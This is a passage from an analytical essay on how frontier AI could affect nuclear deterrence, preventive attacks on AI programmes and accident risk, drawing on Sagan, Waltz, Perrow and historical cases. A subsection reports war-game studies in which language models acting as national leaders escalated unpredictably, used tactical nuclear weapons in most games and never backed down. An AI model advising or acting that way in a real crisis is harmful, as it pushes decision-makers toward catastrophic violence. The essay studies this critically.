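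In the second case, they expect frightened governments to protect their deterrents in dangerous ways. A government might authorize more officers to launch nuclear weapons, in case an enemy assassinated its leader, or build a system that launched them automatically. It could even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile and ruin the world's climate. All of these measures would make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

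Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know which case is more likely. They doubt the prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI will locate nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines, and submarines are hard to find. But Goldstein and Salib think AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

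Fearon, who doesn't discuss their article, is much more confident that deterrence will survive. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He thinks a country made rich by AI would have the same difficulty with any well-prepared nuclear rival. He also objects that if people may imagine AI doing anything physics allows, no defence is possible and there is little point in discussing policy. His conclusion depends on states taking precautions in time, and he admits that some of these could themselves be dangerous.

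Sagan would question whether armed forces will take those precautions in time, and point to China's long delay in securing its early missiles. Winter-Levy also cites research suggesting that the Soviet navy was slow to change how it built and used its submarines. Better countermeasures may therefore exist for years before a state adopts them.

Deterrence could also become more dangerous without failing completely. An attacker needs to be almost certain of success, but its rival may change its plans if it merely suspects it could lose its weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Participants at a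 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) also worried that AI could push states to use their weapons before they lost them.

### What the spread of AI would change

If AI let only one state find or disable its rival's nuclear weapons, giving the rival the same AI might restore the balance. It might also leave each state able to disarm the other.

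A simple calculation shows why the second outcome would be so dangerous. Suppose a government in a crisis thinks there is a probability *q* that its enemy will launch a nuclear attack. If the government waits and the attack comes, it suffers damage *D*. If it strikes first, there is a probability *s* that the enemy's force survives and inflicts the same damage. A government that cares only about limiting damage to itself should strike first when

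*q* > *s*

If the enemy's force has a 95% chance of surviving a first strike, a government has to be more than 95% sure that an attack is coming before launching one. If AI cuts the chance of survival to 40%, the government needs to be only a little more than 40% sure. Only a state with this AI capability has the lower threshold, so if both states have it, the mutual temptation to pre-empt returns.

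The spread of frontier AI would restore mutual vulnerability if AI helped states protect their nuclear weapons at least as much as it helped rivals find them, the second state to get it did so before the first had used its advantage, and that second state had enough time and competence to improve its forces. Spread would instead expose every arsenal if finding weapons remained easier than hiding them, several states could afford the satellites and weapons needed to attack, and none could adapt quickly enough.

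A poor nuclear state that stole a frontier model might use it to hide its own submarines and mobile missiles long before it could find another state's. Netting, decoys and faster trucks are cheap, while searching an ocean requires a huge amount of equipment. But many of these hiding measures don't require frontier AI, so stealing a model would add little to them.

The spread of frontier AI would help more if Pimpale is right about costs, because the danger he describes comes from one state being far ahead. A rival that copied the leader's AI could make its own missiles and decoys more cheaply, if it also had the compute and factories.

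Hacking, by contrast, requires much less equipment. A stolen model could help several states look for flaws in the same command system, although the system's owner could use the same model to repair them. Fearon thinks that two states able to penetrate each other's military networks could be slightly less likely to go to war, because neither could trust its own equipment in a complicated attack. This is more reassuring about planned wars than about crises, when a government might blame an ordinary fault on an enemy hacker.

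### AI in nuclear decisions

AI could also affect deterrence by advising the people who decide whether to fire. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, adapts Waltz's argument to ask whether more AI means more stability, and concludes that under current conditions it doesn't. In Waltz's argument, leaders can easily see how much they would lose in a war. Zatsepina thinks AI could worsen their judgement by giving them less time to decide and advice they can't check.

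Zatsepina's case study is Russia. The Russian word usually translated as deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "holding back" and includes acting early to restrain an opponent, whereas Western governments mainly think of deterrence as threatening a response. An AI system built on one concept could misread a move based on the other. Her main concern is therefore that a system could work exactly as designed and still lead a government to escalate by mistake.

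Zatsepina relies on Russian doctrine, leaders' statements and other scholars' work, and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Her article describes a plausible way AI could cause a crisis, but we can't infer from it how likely this is. She dismisses hopes that AI will improve warning and communication because such improvements depend on trust and openness that rarely exist. But the dangers she describes also depend on choices that governments may not make, such as letting AI advice replace human judgement. Horowitz (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France have all said they won't integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons.

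In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that AI's effect on a nuclear deterrent depends largely on how secure a state thinks its second-strike force is. A confident state has little reason to hand dangerous decisions to machines, but one that fears losing its weapons in minutes may automate its response. He stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence to test such claims. If he is right, a state that stole a frontier model could make the world more dangerous without attacking its rival's arsenal, because the rival might respond to the theft by making its weapons quicker to launch.

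## Why armed forces may favour preventive attacks on AI programmes

A government that fears a rival's AI can wait to see what the rival does with it, or attack the programme before it grows. Under MAIM, governments would openly threaten such attacks and plan for them. Sagan's argument about preventive war suggests that the people who draw up these plans will be more eager than their leaders to use them.

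### Why officers might want to strike early

Sagan gives five reasons why officers look more favourably on preventive war than civilians do. People who choose and train for a military career tend to believe that war is coming and to expect little from diplomacy. They learn to define victory as the defeat of the enemy's forces, so they give less weight to the political and moral drawbacks of an attack. They prefer the offensive because an attacker can follow its own plan and make the enemy react. Their plans seldom extend beyond the coming campaign. Finally, they regard running the postwar world as a job for politicians.

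These habits can change a decision even when nobody reasons badly. Let *w* be the chance that a rival will later use its new strength against the state, *L* the loss if it does, and *e* the chance that attacking now removes the danger. Let *F* be the cost of the fighting and *A* the cost of the aftermath, such as an occupation or the loss of allies. Attacking now is worthwhile when

*w* × *e* × *L* > *F* + *A*

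Suppose *L* is 100, *F* is 30, *A* is 50, and the attack is certain to work. A civilian who counts every cost should attack only if the chance of a later war is above 80%. An officer who leaves the aftermath to politicians would attack if that chance were above 30%. An officer who thinks war is inevitable would attack even after counting the aftermath.

### What American officers proposed

Sagan's best evidence comes from the years when the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and expected to lose its lead. President Truman rejected preventive war in a 1950 broadcast, calling it "the weapon of dictators". That September he fired Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, for recommending it to the press. Other officers kept supporting it in private, and Sagan names six air force generals who expressed sympathy for it.

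In 1953 and 1954 the Air War College produced a study called Project Control. It proposed that the United States take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe, gave up its alliance with China, and dissolved the Cominform, which linked Europe's communist parties. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, responded enthusiastically to a briefing on the study in July 1954. State Department officials complained that it was just another version of preventive war.

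General Nathan Twining went further in an August 1953 memorandum to the Joint Chiefs, warning that the Soviet Union would soon have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States, whose survival would then depend on the whims of "proven barbarians". He wanted the United States to be ready for general war if it had not achieved its aims by other means before then. The Joint Chiefs' final position was more moderate, but in November 1954 Radford told the National Security Council that the Chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviets had plenty of atomic weapons.

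Civilian leaders refused for several reasons. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, predicted that an atomic attack would not make Moscow surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans, as well as allies, would find such an attack repugnant, which would make it hard to build a decent order afterwards. President Eisenhower had no moral objection, according to Sagan, but he doubted that war was inevitable and was appalled by what would follow a victory. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" He described a ruined and starving territory stretching from central Germany to the Pacific. In the formula's terms, Eisenhower put *w* lower than his generals did and thought *A* was enormous.

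Sagan doesn't claim that the United States nearly launched a preventive war, and he acknowledges that soldiers and civilians did not divide perfectly over the idea. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann also called for preventive war. When China entered the Korean War in November 1950, Truman's senior officers and civilian advisers both recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea. Von Neumann's example suggests that a narrow strategic calculation can persuade a brilliant scientist as easily as a general. This matters for AI because governments depend heavily on scientists to explain it.

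### China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan

In the early 1960s American officials argued about whether to stop China from getting the bomb. The State Department expected China to remain weak and cautious even with nuclear weapons, and feared that an unprovoked attack would damage America's reputation. The Joint Chiefs thought a Chinese bomb would seriously affect American security. They judged a conventional attack on the nuclear sites feasible, but recommended considering nuclear weapons as well.

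This looks like the same split as before, but the civilians were much more tempted to use force. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and that one option was to send saboteurs from Taiwan. American officials asked the Soviets to help, or at least not to object. The Soviets refused, and according to Sagan, fear of Soviet retaliation was a key reason the United States did not attack.

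The roles changed in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. The Soviet military put air force units on alert and practised bombing targets that resembled Chinese nuclear facilities, but the civilian leaders in the Politburo did not approve an attack. Sagan attributes this partly to an American nuclear alert, which suggested that Washington might oppose an attack. That explanation is doubtful, because in a 2003 article Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri traced the alert to President Nixon's wish to frighten Moscow into helping him end the Vietnam War.

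In the autumn of 1962, senior Pakistani officers urged President Ayub Khan, a general who had taken power in a coup, to attack India while its army was fighting China. He declined. In September 1965, however, his government went to war over Kashmir, hoping to win before India finished building up its forces. The case of Pakistan under military rule fits Sagan's theory well, but neither country had nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether fear of nuclear retaliation would have stopped Pakistan's generals.

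### Are soldiers really more aggressive?

Waltz thinks soldiers may be more cautious than civilians. Generals dislike uncertainty and don't want to fight even conventional wars under unfamiliar conditions. Nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like, or what would happen after the first city was hit. He concludes that preventing a very destructive war doesn't require civilian control.

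Sagan accepts that officers may be no keener than civilians to use force in an ordinary crisis, but he thinks preventive war is different. The attacker chooses when to strike and follows a prepared plan, so officers face less of the uncertainty they dislike.

*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) was the first statistical test of whether officers are more cautious than civilian leaders. Sechser found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start armed disputes, and that states with strong civilian control started fewer. Civilian leaders can punish officers for a failed military action, so the caution of American generals may result from civilian oversight rather than from military experience.

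This supports Sagan less than it first appears to. Soldiers are more likely to seize power and keep it where neighbours threaten the country's territory, so the same rivalries could cause both military rule and war. The study also covers the start of armed disputes in general, of which preventive attacks are only a small part. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* (2026) cites contrary research, which found that dictatorships run by a group, including military ones, were more restrained than other dictatorships.

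Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer test, and civilians have ordered most of the famous ones. The Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin ordered the 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel's chief of staff supported the raid, but the heads of military intelligence and of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, opposed it. Ehud Olmert, also a civilian, ordered the bombing of a Syrian reactor as prime minister in 2007. Fuhrmann reports that the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. William Perry, the civilian US defence secretary during the 1994 North Korean nuclear crisis, later said the government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's programme.

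These cases show that civilian control is not enough to rule out preventive attacks, because civilian leaders can reach the same conclusion as Twining when they are frightened enough. This is consistent with Sagan's argument, since he never claimed that civilians always refuse to attack.

### What makes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Attacks were more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when a highly autocratic government ran the programme, and when the two had very different foreign policies. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Another research team later reproduced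 the paper's estimate for earlier violent conflict using the same data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the choice of cases.

Some governments have given reasons for not attacking that conflict with the finding about deterrence. Fuhrmann notes that the United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean sites partly because it feared the military consequences. India worried that other countries would condemn a raid on Kahuta. President George W. Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy. These fears may have mattered in particular cases without producing a clear pattern across the data. Leaders' accounts may also be unreliable because they prefer to remember themselves as prudent.

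The study doesn't test Sagan's claim that officers are more eager than civilians, because it compares states, not their advisers. Its results are a bigger problem for Waltz, who thought the risk of punishment would make leaders careful. But Waltz was mainly concerned with nuclear punishment, and the statistics cover attacks on states without nuclear weapons. He also found preventive strikes against nuclear-armed states hard to imagine, but Fuhrmann responds with cases in which governments considered them, including the Soviet plans against China in 1969. Iraq even fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant during the 1991 Gulf War, though they landed nowhere near it.

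Nuclear facilities have been attacked despite their civilian status. Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian power station under construction at Bushehr during the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq's own Osirak reactor was attacked even though France had supplied it for peaceful research and international inspectors monitored it. These attacks set a bad precedent for AI, because the data centres that train the most powerful models also serve ordinary businesses.

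### What the raid on Osirak achieved

Waltz thought Israel's raid on Osiraq had hardened Arab determination to get the bomb. Twenty-four years later, Reiter used memoirs by Iraqi scientists to reach a similar conclusion in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. He argues that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb and may have brought one closer.

How much danger the raid removed depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that it could make about 1 kilogram a year, Iraqi scientists 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Iraq would have needed five years to make enough for its first bomb by the CIA's estimate, but under eight months by the Israelis'.

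Reiter thinks the lower estimates are more realistic, and doubts that Iraq could have removed the plutonium in secret. To collect enough for one bomb, workers would have had to make about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians were there continuously, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and put him to work on a secret weapons programme. According to Reiter, the nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their facilities.

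Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best available. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, and argues that losing the reactor forced it to enrich uranium, which was much harder for Iraq than making plutonium. Reiter replies that Iraq had not yet solved many problems of bomb design, so it would probably have had no weapon by 1991 even without the raid.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of each argument. Using new Iraqi sources, she finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also started a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* links the raid to what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success makes the attacker less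 secure in the long run.

The raid had one benefit that its critics can underrate. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, note that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. An attack can make foreign suppliers wary, and losing a supplier may set a programme back more than losing a building. AI programmes depend on a handful of companies for advanced chips, so an attack that persuaded those companies to stop selling could cause a longer delay than the physical damage.

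An attack on an AI programme could also repeat the raid's worst effect. If a foreign power bombed a private AI company's data centres, the company might lose its investors, but its government might instead take over the work, fund it and hide it. The attacker would then face a secret military programme in place of a business it could partly observe. The developers would also stop publishing research and releasing models, which give outsiders much of what they know about the work.

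### The attacks on Iran

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli or American attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, and two former heads of Mossad had suggested that a nuclear Iran would not threaten Israel's existence. Iran had also spread its programme over many sites and might have hidden others, so an attack seemed unlikely to work.

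One of these conditions changed in 2024, when Iran and Israel fired missiles directly at each other's territory. On 13 June 2025, a day after the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The attack therefore fits the theory better than it fits the prediction. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. One of their most persistent justifications was that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon.

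Elected civilians ordered both campaigns. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had publicly argued for force for more than a decade. For part of that time, the best-known doubters were former intelligence chiefs. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern Sagan found in Washington in the 1950s. But little of the advice American and Israeli generals gave in private has been published, so we can't conclude from these campaigns that officers were reluctant.

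An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the 2025 attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. War resumed about eight months later, which fits Waltz's warning that an attacker may have to strike repeatedly.

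The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that bombing a research reactor that might one day contribute to a weapon can have quite different effects from bombing a state that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel. As Fuhrmann and Kreps had pointed out, Iran had trained its own engineers and could rebuild. The same distinction applies between a country that has merely copied an AI model and one that can train its own, because the second would keep its knowledge after losing its machines.

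### Who would advise an attack on AI

Several groups would advise a government about a rival's AI programme, and each has its own reasons to favour or oppose an attack.

Armed forces would plan any missile strike and much of the hacking, so Sagan's reasons apply to them directly. Cyber operations add another reason. A military unit may spend months getting into a rival's network and lose access overnight when the rival updates its software. Its officers then have reason to recommend sabotage while they still can, even if the danger is years away.

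Intelligence agencies would have to judge how close a rival was to something dangerous. An agency with a good source inside an AI company might oppose sabotage, because the investigation afterwards could expose the source. But if an agency did warn of danger, leaders would have few ways to check the warning, since hardly anyone else would have seen the evidence.

Company executives understand the technology best, but they would also profit if a competitor's data centres stopped working. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, have already helped to shape the debate by writing *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks. Executives also have reason to be cautious, because any company that encouraged an attack on a rival would have to expect one on its own buildings. Iran listed American companies' data centres as targets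 in 2026.

Sagan wants elected or otherwise independent leaders to hear all of this and weigh it against the drawbacks that specialists leave out. A company's control over its AI doesn't provide that check. The company's managers are civilians, but their duty is to the company, they can't see most classified intelligence, and they have no authority over war. They can delay handing a model to the armed forces or refuse to help plan an attack, which is useful but doesn't stop a government from attacking by other means.

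The US president commands the armed forces, but secret military cyber operations face looser rules than other covert action. The CIA needs a written presidential finding before it secretly sabotages a foreign facility. A 2018 law generally treats secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which doesn't require a finding. Officials may therefore approve the sabotage of a data centre with much less debate than Truman or Eisenhower heard.

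China has firm political control of its armed forces, but not the checks and balances Sagan has in mind. Waltz observed in 1981 that China's military and civilian authorities were fused. Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party, also chairs the commission that commands the military, and he has removed many senior officers in recent years. His generals probably couldn't force him into a preventive attack, but they might be afraid to tell him that an attack he wanted would fail.

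### Would civilians refuse again?

Most of the objections that kept the United States from launching a preventive war concerned a large, open attack. Truman's advisers expected such an attack to horrify the public and the allies, and Eisenhower didn't want to govern a ruined Soviet Union. Secret sabotage of a data centre might kill nobody, require no occupation and let the attacker deny responsibility.

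Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, suggests how much this matters. In 2012 the New York Times journalist David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had developed it, and that Presidents Bush and Obama had approved the operation. Neither government has officially acknowledged this. If the report is right, Bush was willing to sabotage Iran's centrifuges even though he would not bomb Syria's reactor.

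Suppose *L* is 100 and secret sabotage lowers the losses from the operation to 5 and those from the aftermath to 10. If the sabotage is sure to work, even a careful civilian should approve it when the chance of later harm is above 15%. But sabotage is seldom sure to work, and if it has only a 20% chance of removing the danger, the threshold rises to 75%.

The strongest civilian argument against attacking an AI programme may be that it would achieve little, which was also NSC-68's first objection to bombing the Soviet Union. Officers who like decisive operations may be slow to accept this. The objection that a nuclear-armed state might retaliate, which protected China in the 1960s, also still applies. In a clash between the United States and China, that state would be the target of the attack.

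### The early safe window

Waltz thought a nuclear programme was safe to attack only in its early stage, before the country could have a bomb. That stage usually lasts for years, so rivals have time to notice it and argue about what to do.

A state that steals a frontier model may have no comparable early stage. It can use the model as soon as it has the copy, perhaps months before anyone discovers the theft. Whether this makes attacking the state dangerous depends on what else it has.

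| Holder of the stolen model | Danger of attacking it | What an attack could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear state with one server | Conventional or cyber retaliation | The server, if the attacker can find it, but not hidden copies |
| Non-nuclear state building large data centres | Conventional or cyber retaliation, perhaps against the attacker's own data centres | The ability to use the model widely or train a successor, for a time |
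| Nuclear-armed state | Nuclear retaliation from the first day | The same, at far greater risk |

Attacking a thief without nuclear weapons could remain fairly safe for much longer than in the window Waltz describes, because AI doesn't let the thief threaten retaliation on a nuclear scale. However, the chance to remove the model by attacking may pass before anyone knows it existed. If the thief has nuclear weapons, there is never a time when an attack is fairly safe.

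Only large data centres resemble the programmes Waltz discussed. They take a long time to build, satellites can see them, and the state can't train its next frontier model until they are running. Officers who believe in "better now than later" would want to attack them during construction. But leaders would know least then about what the machines were for, and the owner could truthfully say that most of the machines would serve ordinary customers.

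### Language models as advisers

Governments may also ask AI models for advice in a crisis. Sagan's organizational reasons don't apply to a model in the same way, because it has no career to protect and no service budget to increase. It could still have learned similar habits of argument from the vast amount of writing about war in its training data.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes a simulation with eight fictional countries. In each run, one language model played all eight, and on each of 14 turns every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at times, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and some built up arms even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version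 of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and behave safely.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 games simulating a nuclear crisis. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose to give way, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known final turn. This resembles the effect of a closing window on Twining, since in both cases the time left to act seemed to matter more than the opponent's latest move.

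Human players also escalate in war games, so the models' behaviour needs a human baseline. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the experts' teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions.

None of these simulations comes close to showing what a real government would do on a model's advice. In Rivera's and Payne's games, the models made the decisions themselves, with no president to question them about allies or the aftermath. Using a nuclear weapon in a game harms no one, so a model that has identified the scenario as a game has less reason to avoid it. Small changes in the instructions can also change how a model plays, and developers have since released more capable models. A better test of Sagan's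 worry would give real officials a model's advice about a rival's data centres, give other officials the same facts without the advice, and compare how many in each group chose to attack.

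## Why organizations have accidents with dangerous technology

A nuclear war could also begin without anyone deciding to start it. Waltz and Sagan agree that stable deterrence requires arsenals that don't go off by accident. Waltz expects governments to meet this requirement because they obviously want to. Sagan doubts that their wanting to is enough. He relies on a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

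### Perrow's theory

Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) opens with an example of someone missing a job interview. After a mishap with the coffee pot, they rush out and leave the car keys in the locked apartment. A friend has the spare key, and the neighbour's car has broken down. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, so every taxi is taken. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, points out that each failure was trivial and had a backup, so no single failure explains the missed interview.

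The bus and the taxi look like separate ways to reach the interview, but one labour dispute makes both unavailable. Perrow calls this interactive complexity: parts of a system affect each other in ways nobody planned and people can't easily see. Engineers can't check for every such effect in a large system. A machine with only 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three.

A tightly coupled system has little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Cars driving nose to tail on a motorway are tightly coupled, because a driver who brakes suddenly may cause a pile-up. If the drivers leave long gaps, sudden braking does no harm.

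A system that is complicated or can fail quickly, but not both, is manageable. A university is complicated, but its staff usually have time to fix a problem such as a muddled timetable. A dam can fail quickly, but it is simple enough for engineers to foresee most of the ways it might. A nuclear power plant is complicated and can fail quickly, so its operators may face an unfamiliar fault that is already spreading, and their first attempts to fix it may make it worse.

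The two properties also require opposite kinds of management. People dealing with an unfamiliar fault need freedom to improvise, but in a process without slack, everyone must follow central instructions immediately. Perrow thought no organization could do both well. He concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however hard its managers try to prevent one. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, though they may be very rare.

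Nuclear forces are both complex and tightly coupled, partly because governments want them to be. The weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver's name for this problem, the "always/never dilemma". The ability to retaliate within minutes requires tight coupling, and a worldwide network of radars, bombers and missiles is bound to be complex.

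### The case for reliable organizations

In the mid-1980s Todd LaPorte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that some hazardous organizations had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company, and flight operations on two American aircraft carriers, and their work became known as high reliability theory. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) explains that they deliberately chose organizations that already performed very well. Their cases can therefore show that such performance is possible, but not how many organizations with the same habits fail.

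Sagan draws three main remedies from this work. An organization should have backups for its important parts, so that one failure does little harm. It should learn by trial and error, correcting its procedures when something goes wrong. It should also build a strong safety culture through training and discipline, so that people behave reliably even when nobody is watching. The second remedy fits the Berkeley researchers less well, since according to Bourrier they rejected the idea that trial and error was the best way to manage such risks. They were interested in organizations for which one failure could end the whole industry.

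Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the Berkeley cases don't contradict Perrow, since those systems are safe largely because they are loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights in bad weather.

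War can remove that slack. Dulac and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A good peacetime record is therefore weak evidence of how nuclear forces would behave in a crisis, when an accident would matter most.

They also think Perrow was too gloomy, because the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups. Engineers can also reduce complexity by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplifying a design, or separating its parts. But complex, tightly coupled designs usually exist because they do more or work faster, so somebody has to accept a less capable system.

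### How the remedies backfire

Sagan, in his chapter of the book with Waltz, argues that each remedy can cause accidents of its own.

Backups work well only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three safety devices fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million uses. But if the devices share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 uses, all three will fail together about that often, and a fourth device on the same supply will hardly help. Each backup also makes the system harder to understand, so a shared weakness can stay hidden for years.

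A backup can itself cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues note that engineers had installed the piece as an additional safety feature. Organizations keep adding backups anyway, partly because they need to be seen doing something after an accident and partly because a new backup brings some department more staff and money.

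Blame makes it harder for organizations to learn from accidents. Senior managers have an incentive to blame the operator, because this clears them of responsibility and firing someone usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Organizations can also withhold information from each other. The engineers at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the safety of nuclear weapons, worried about the weapons more than the air force did, and eventually the air force stopped telling them about every accident.

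A strong culture has a similar drawback. Soldiers who are proud of their unit will follow its safety rules carefully, but they may also dismiss outside critics. Sagan thinks such loyalty can also encourage them to cover up anything that would embarrass the unit.

Perrow's two properties also leave out the rivalry between branches, which Sagan stresses throughout his work. Sagan thinks this rivalry helps explain why organizations build dangerous systems and learn so little from their mistakes.

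### Four American cases

Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (Princeton University Press, 1993), which its publisher describes as based on formerly classified archives. Three of the incidents he found happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten long-range missiles for test flights. When the Cuban missile crisis began, the Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them. At 4:00 a.m. on 26 October, the base launched the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's finding that leaders in Washington didn't know about the launch. Soviet intelligence might have learned that the base was arming its missiles and taken the launch for an attack.

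The test went ahead because it was already scheduled and nobody responsible had considered how it would look during a crisis. The danger was probably smaller than it sounds, since the Soviet Union had no satellites in 1962 that could detect a launch. But the people who allowed the test had not worked this out beforehand, and the procedures stayed the same afterwards.

At the height of the crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously violated the safety rules by altering the controls of their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own. They wanted the missiles ready as soon as possible, which served the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma at the expense of the "never" half. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep senior commanders from finding out. Because the commanders didn't know about the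 problem, the procedures again stayed the same.

On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the North American Air Defense Command was told that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. It discovered the mistake only when no explosion occurred. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, and a satellite had appeared on the radar near Cuba at about the same time. Either event alone would have been easier to recognize. The command had allowed a simulation to run on equipment being used to detect a real attack, and it didn't change this routine afterward. In October 1973, during a nuclear alert over the Arab-Israeli war, American commands repeated accident-prone operations from 1962.

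The fourth case began with a sensible worry about false alarms. Around 1960 the United States built a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would need to know whether its communications had failed or the Soviets had destroyed it, so they installed sensors there to report a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command also wanted a source of warning under its own control, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead. The bomber carried nuclear weapons because it belonged to a force that stayed in the air ready for war.

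According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters imagined that the bomber might crash and set off one of its own bombs. Headquarters would then have lost contact with both the radar station and the bomber, and the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, all of which would have suggested a Soviet attack. An unarmed plane could have watched the station without this risk.

In January 1968 a B-52 caught fire and crashed about seven miles from Thule. *Command and Control* traces the fire to rubber cushions that blocked a heating vent. The conventional explosives in the plane's nuclear bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. In response, civilian leaders ended the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air, but the Strategic Air Command went on planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

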